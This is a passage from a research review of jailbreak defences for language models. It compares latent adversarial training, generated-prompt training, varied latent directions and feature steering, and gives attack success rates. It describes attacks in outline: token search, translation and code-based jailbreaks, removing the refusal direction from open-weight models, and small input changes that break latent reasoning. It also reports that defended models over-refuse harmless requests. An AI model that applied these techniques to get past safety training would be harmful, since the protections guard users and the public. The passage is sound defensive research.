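| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
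| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

LAT reduced the success of the token search from 39% to 9%, but generated prompts still broke 94% of the behaviours. A behaviour counted as broken if any of 1,024 prompts succeeded, so the share of prompts that worked could be much lower than 94%. If each prompt had an independent 0.3% chance of working, for example, at least one would work about 95% of the time.

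The number of tries can't explain the whole result, though, because the attack with random edits also had 1,000 tries per behaviour and never succeeded against the LAT model. LAT had made the model resistant to scrambled versions of harmful requests but left it vulnerable to fluent prompts of a different kind.

Training on generated prompts alone had the opposite effect. It reduced the success of generated prompts to 23%, but random edits still succeeded on 88% of behaviours. The model had learned to refuse many more prompts without becoming consistent around them, whereas CAT had made it consistent around too few. The any-attack rate, which counts a behaviour as broken if at least one attack succeeds, was 88% in both cases. DAT enforces consistency around many varied prompts, which reduced the rate to 36%.

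The comparison favours DAT somewhat, since its training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the generated prompts in the test. The perturbations were also "local" only in a loose sense, because Hu and colleagues set the radius so high that it had no effect and limited perturbations only by the number of search steps, which was 20 for Llama.

Training on more prompts helped, but their quality mattered too. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of the generated-prompt attack from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues instead trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts, the attack succeeded on 61% of behaviours, compared with 54% after training on a single effective prompt.

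DAT also made the model less helpful, reducing the share of harmless requests it answered from 66% to 46%. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT reduced the any-attack rate from 100% to 18%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 75% to 46%. Some of the added robustness may therefore come from refusing anything that looks suspicious. Circuit breakers avoided this loss on Llama, but their training data had included the requests in this test. Hu and colleagues also tried milder settings of DAT. The resulting models answered harmless requests at close to the original rate and resisted generated prompts about as well as models trained with earlier adversarial methods.

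### Searching for more varied perturbations

Latent training might also get better coverage by varying its perturbations. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that targeted LAT always pushes a model towards the same kind of harmful answer, usually plain compliance. Real jailbreaks produce other kinds too, such as role play, computer code or answers in another language.

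The method searches for many directions at once. It adds each direction to the activations at an early layer and records the average shift at a deeper layer. The shifts become the columns of a matrix, and the search maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This sum is large when the shifts are long and point different ways. For two shifts of length 1, the nuclear norm is √2, or about 1.41, if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests whichever direction is added.

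The researchers compared this method with LAT and DAT on three models and seven attacks. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 100 in the first three columns:

| Training | Token search | Translation | Code-based attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 29.79 | 9.97 | 22.34 | 9.97% |
| Targeted LAT | 4.54 | 4.21 | 19.24 | 38.44% |
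| DAT | 3.33 | 4.12 | 18.96 | 27.43% |
| Varied directions | 2.15 | 3.45 | 8.32 | 19.52% |

Targeted LAT protected well against the token search and somewhat against translation, but very little against the code-based attack. DAT's generated prompts hardly improved protection against the code-based attack, so its wider coverage of ordinary language did not extend to code. Varying the latent directions reduced that attack's score by more than half, even though training used no code-based prompts. The pattern was similar on the other two models.

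An experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B suggests that the variety of training directions mattered more than their number. Training with the 64 most dissimilar directions protected the model as well as training with all 512, while training with a single targeted direction left it much more vulnerable. This is some of the best evidence that latent training can protect against unfamiliar prompts. It also suggests that a model has to be consistent under perturbations that produce many kinds of bad behaviour. The team acknowledges that adding a vector to the activations explores only local, linear directions.

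### How much usefulness does the protection cost?

A more selective defence might change only the parts of a model's activations that respond to jailbreaks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. The defence in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* finds features that change when a harmful request appears inside a jailbreak and shifts them back while the model runs.

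The paper compares this steering with LAT on four models and twelve jailbreaks. Each cell below gives safety followed by usefulness, both out of 100. Safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers, and usefulness averages general knowledge, instruction following and fluency. The steering results use settings that lower none of these three measures by more than 10 points:

| Model | No defence | LAT | Feature steering |
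|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 80.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 |

LAT made every model safer against real jailbreaks, but its effect on usefulness varied widely. On Qwen, it beat these steering settings on both safety and usefulness. On Llama, the instruction-following score fell from 84.5 to 17.4 and fluency from 99.8 to 31.6. Nonsensical output is usually harmless, so Llama's safety score of 99.8 may partly reflect a broken model rather than reliable refusals. Sheshadri and colleagues' version of LAT did much less damage to a similar Llama model, so the choice of settings probably contributed to these drops.

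Steering has the advantage that a developer can adjust its strength after training. The paper reports that steering reached safety comparable to LAT's on Llama while preserving much more usefulness. But at full strength, usefulness fell to 31.2. The comparison isn't entirely even, because LAT had about twice as much training data.

### Refusal becomes more concentrated

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also changes how a model represents refusal. Earlier work found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in latent space, and that removing this direction from a model's activations makes it comply with many more harmful requests. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, which would make refusal harder to remove.

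One study compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbed embeddings, and one trained with untargeted perturbations at layer 4, a form of latent adversarial training (LAT). It took the differences in activations within 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and split them into perpendicular components. LAT had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, with the first two components explaining about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in the one trained with perturbed embeddings.

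They then removed each model's own refusal direction and gave it 520 harmful requests. The LAT model refused 16.9% of them, the original 20.4%, and the model trained with perturbed embeddings 38.1%. The confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap, so LAT may be no worse than ordinary safety training, but it clearly gave less protection than perturbing the embeddings. The LAT model held up somewhat better when Abbas and colleagues used a direction from another model, but its own direction was the most damaging for all three models.

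This attack requires access to the activations, so it matters mainly for models with public weights. It also removes a whole direction regardless of how large the change is, so consistency within a latent ball does not guarantee robustness to it. The study covers only one model, and targeted LAT might change refusal differently.

### When hidden states stay steady but answers fail

So far, the question has been whether a model's answer stays the same when its hidden states change. Small changes in the hidden states themselves can be a misleading sign of robustness, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*. They tested eight latent reasoning models, which work through a problem using a few continuous vectors instead of written steps. They did not study LAT.

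Three of the models read images as well as text. Changing each colour value by at most 4/255 reduced the accuracy of one of them, LVR, from 72% to 0.33% on a visual benchmark. Yet in these three models the reasoning vectors hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to 0.99 between the vectors for the clean and attacked images. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

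A change in the vectors could matter even if their similarity stays high. Two vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, and a steep network could respond strongly to that difference. To test whether the change mattered, the researchers swapped the vectors. On clean images, LVR was 72% accurate whether it used its own vectors, vectors from attacked images, or zeros. On attacked images, its accuracy was 0% in all three cases. The attack had changed the answer through a route that bypassed the reasoning vectors, so their stability didn't show whether the model was robust.

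The five text-only models behaved differently. Adding five chosen tokens to school maths problems reduced the accuracy of one, CODI, from 56% to 3.9%. CODI is built on Llama-3.2-1B, which writes out its reasoning and whose accuracy fell only from 40.7% to 25.3%. With the tokens added, CODI's reasoning vectors had an average similarity of 0.76 to the original vectors. If their lengths stayed the same, this corresponds to a distance of about 0.69 times a vector's length, so a latent ball would need roughly that radius to contain the change caused by a real input.

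When CoLaR received an attacked question, replacing its reasoning vectors with those from the clean question raised its accuracy from 0% to 25.3%, close to the 27.3% it scored without an attack. The same swap raised RoT's accuracy only from 0.7% to 1.0%. Keeping the reasoning vectors steady would therefore have protected CoLaR almost completely but RoT hardly at all.
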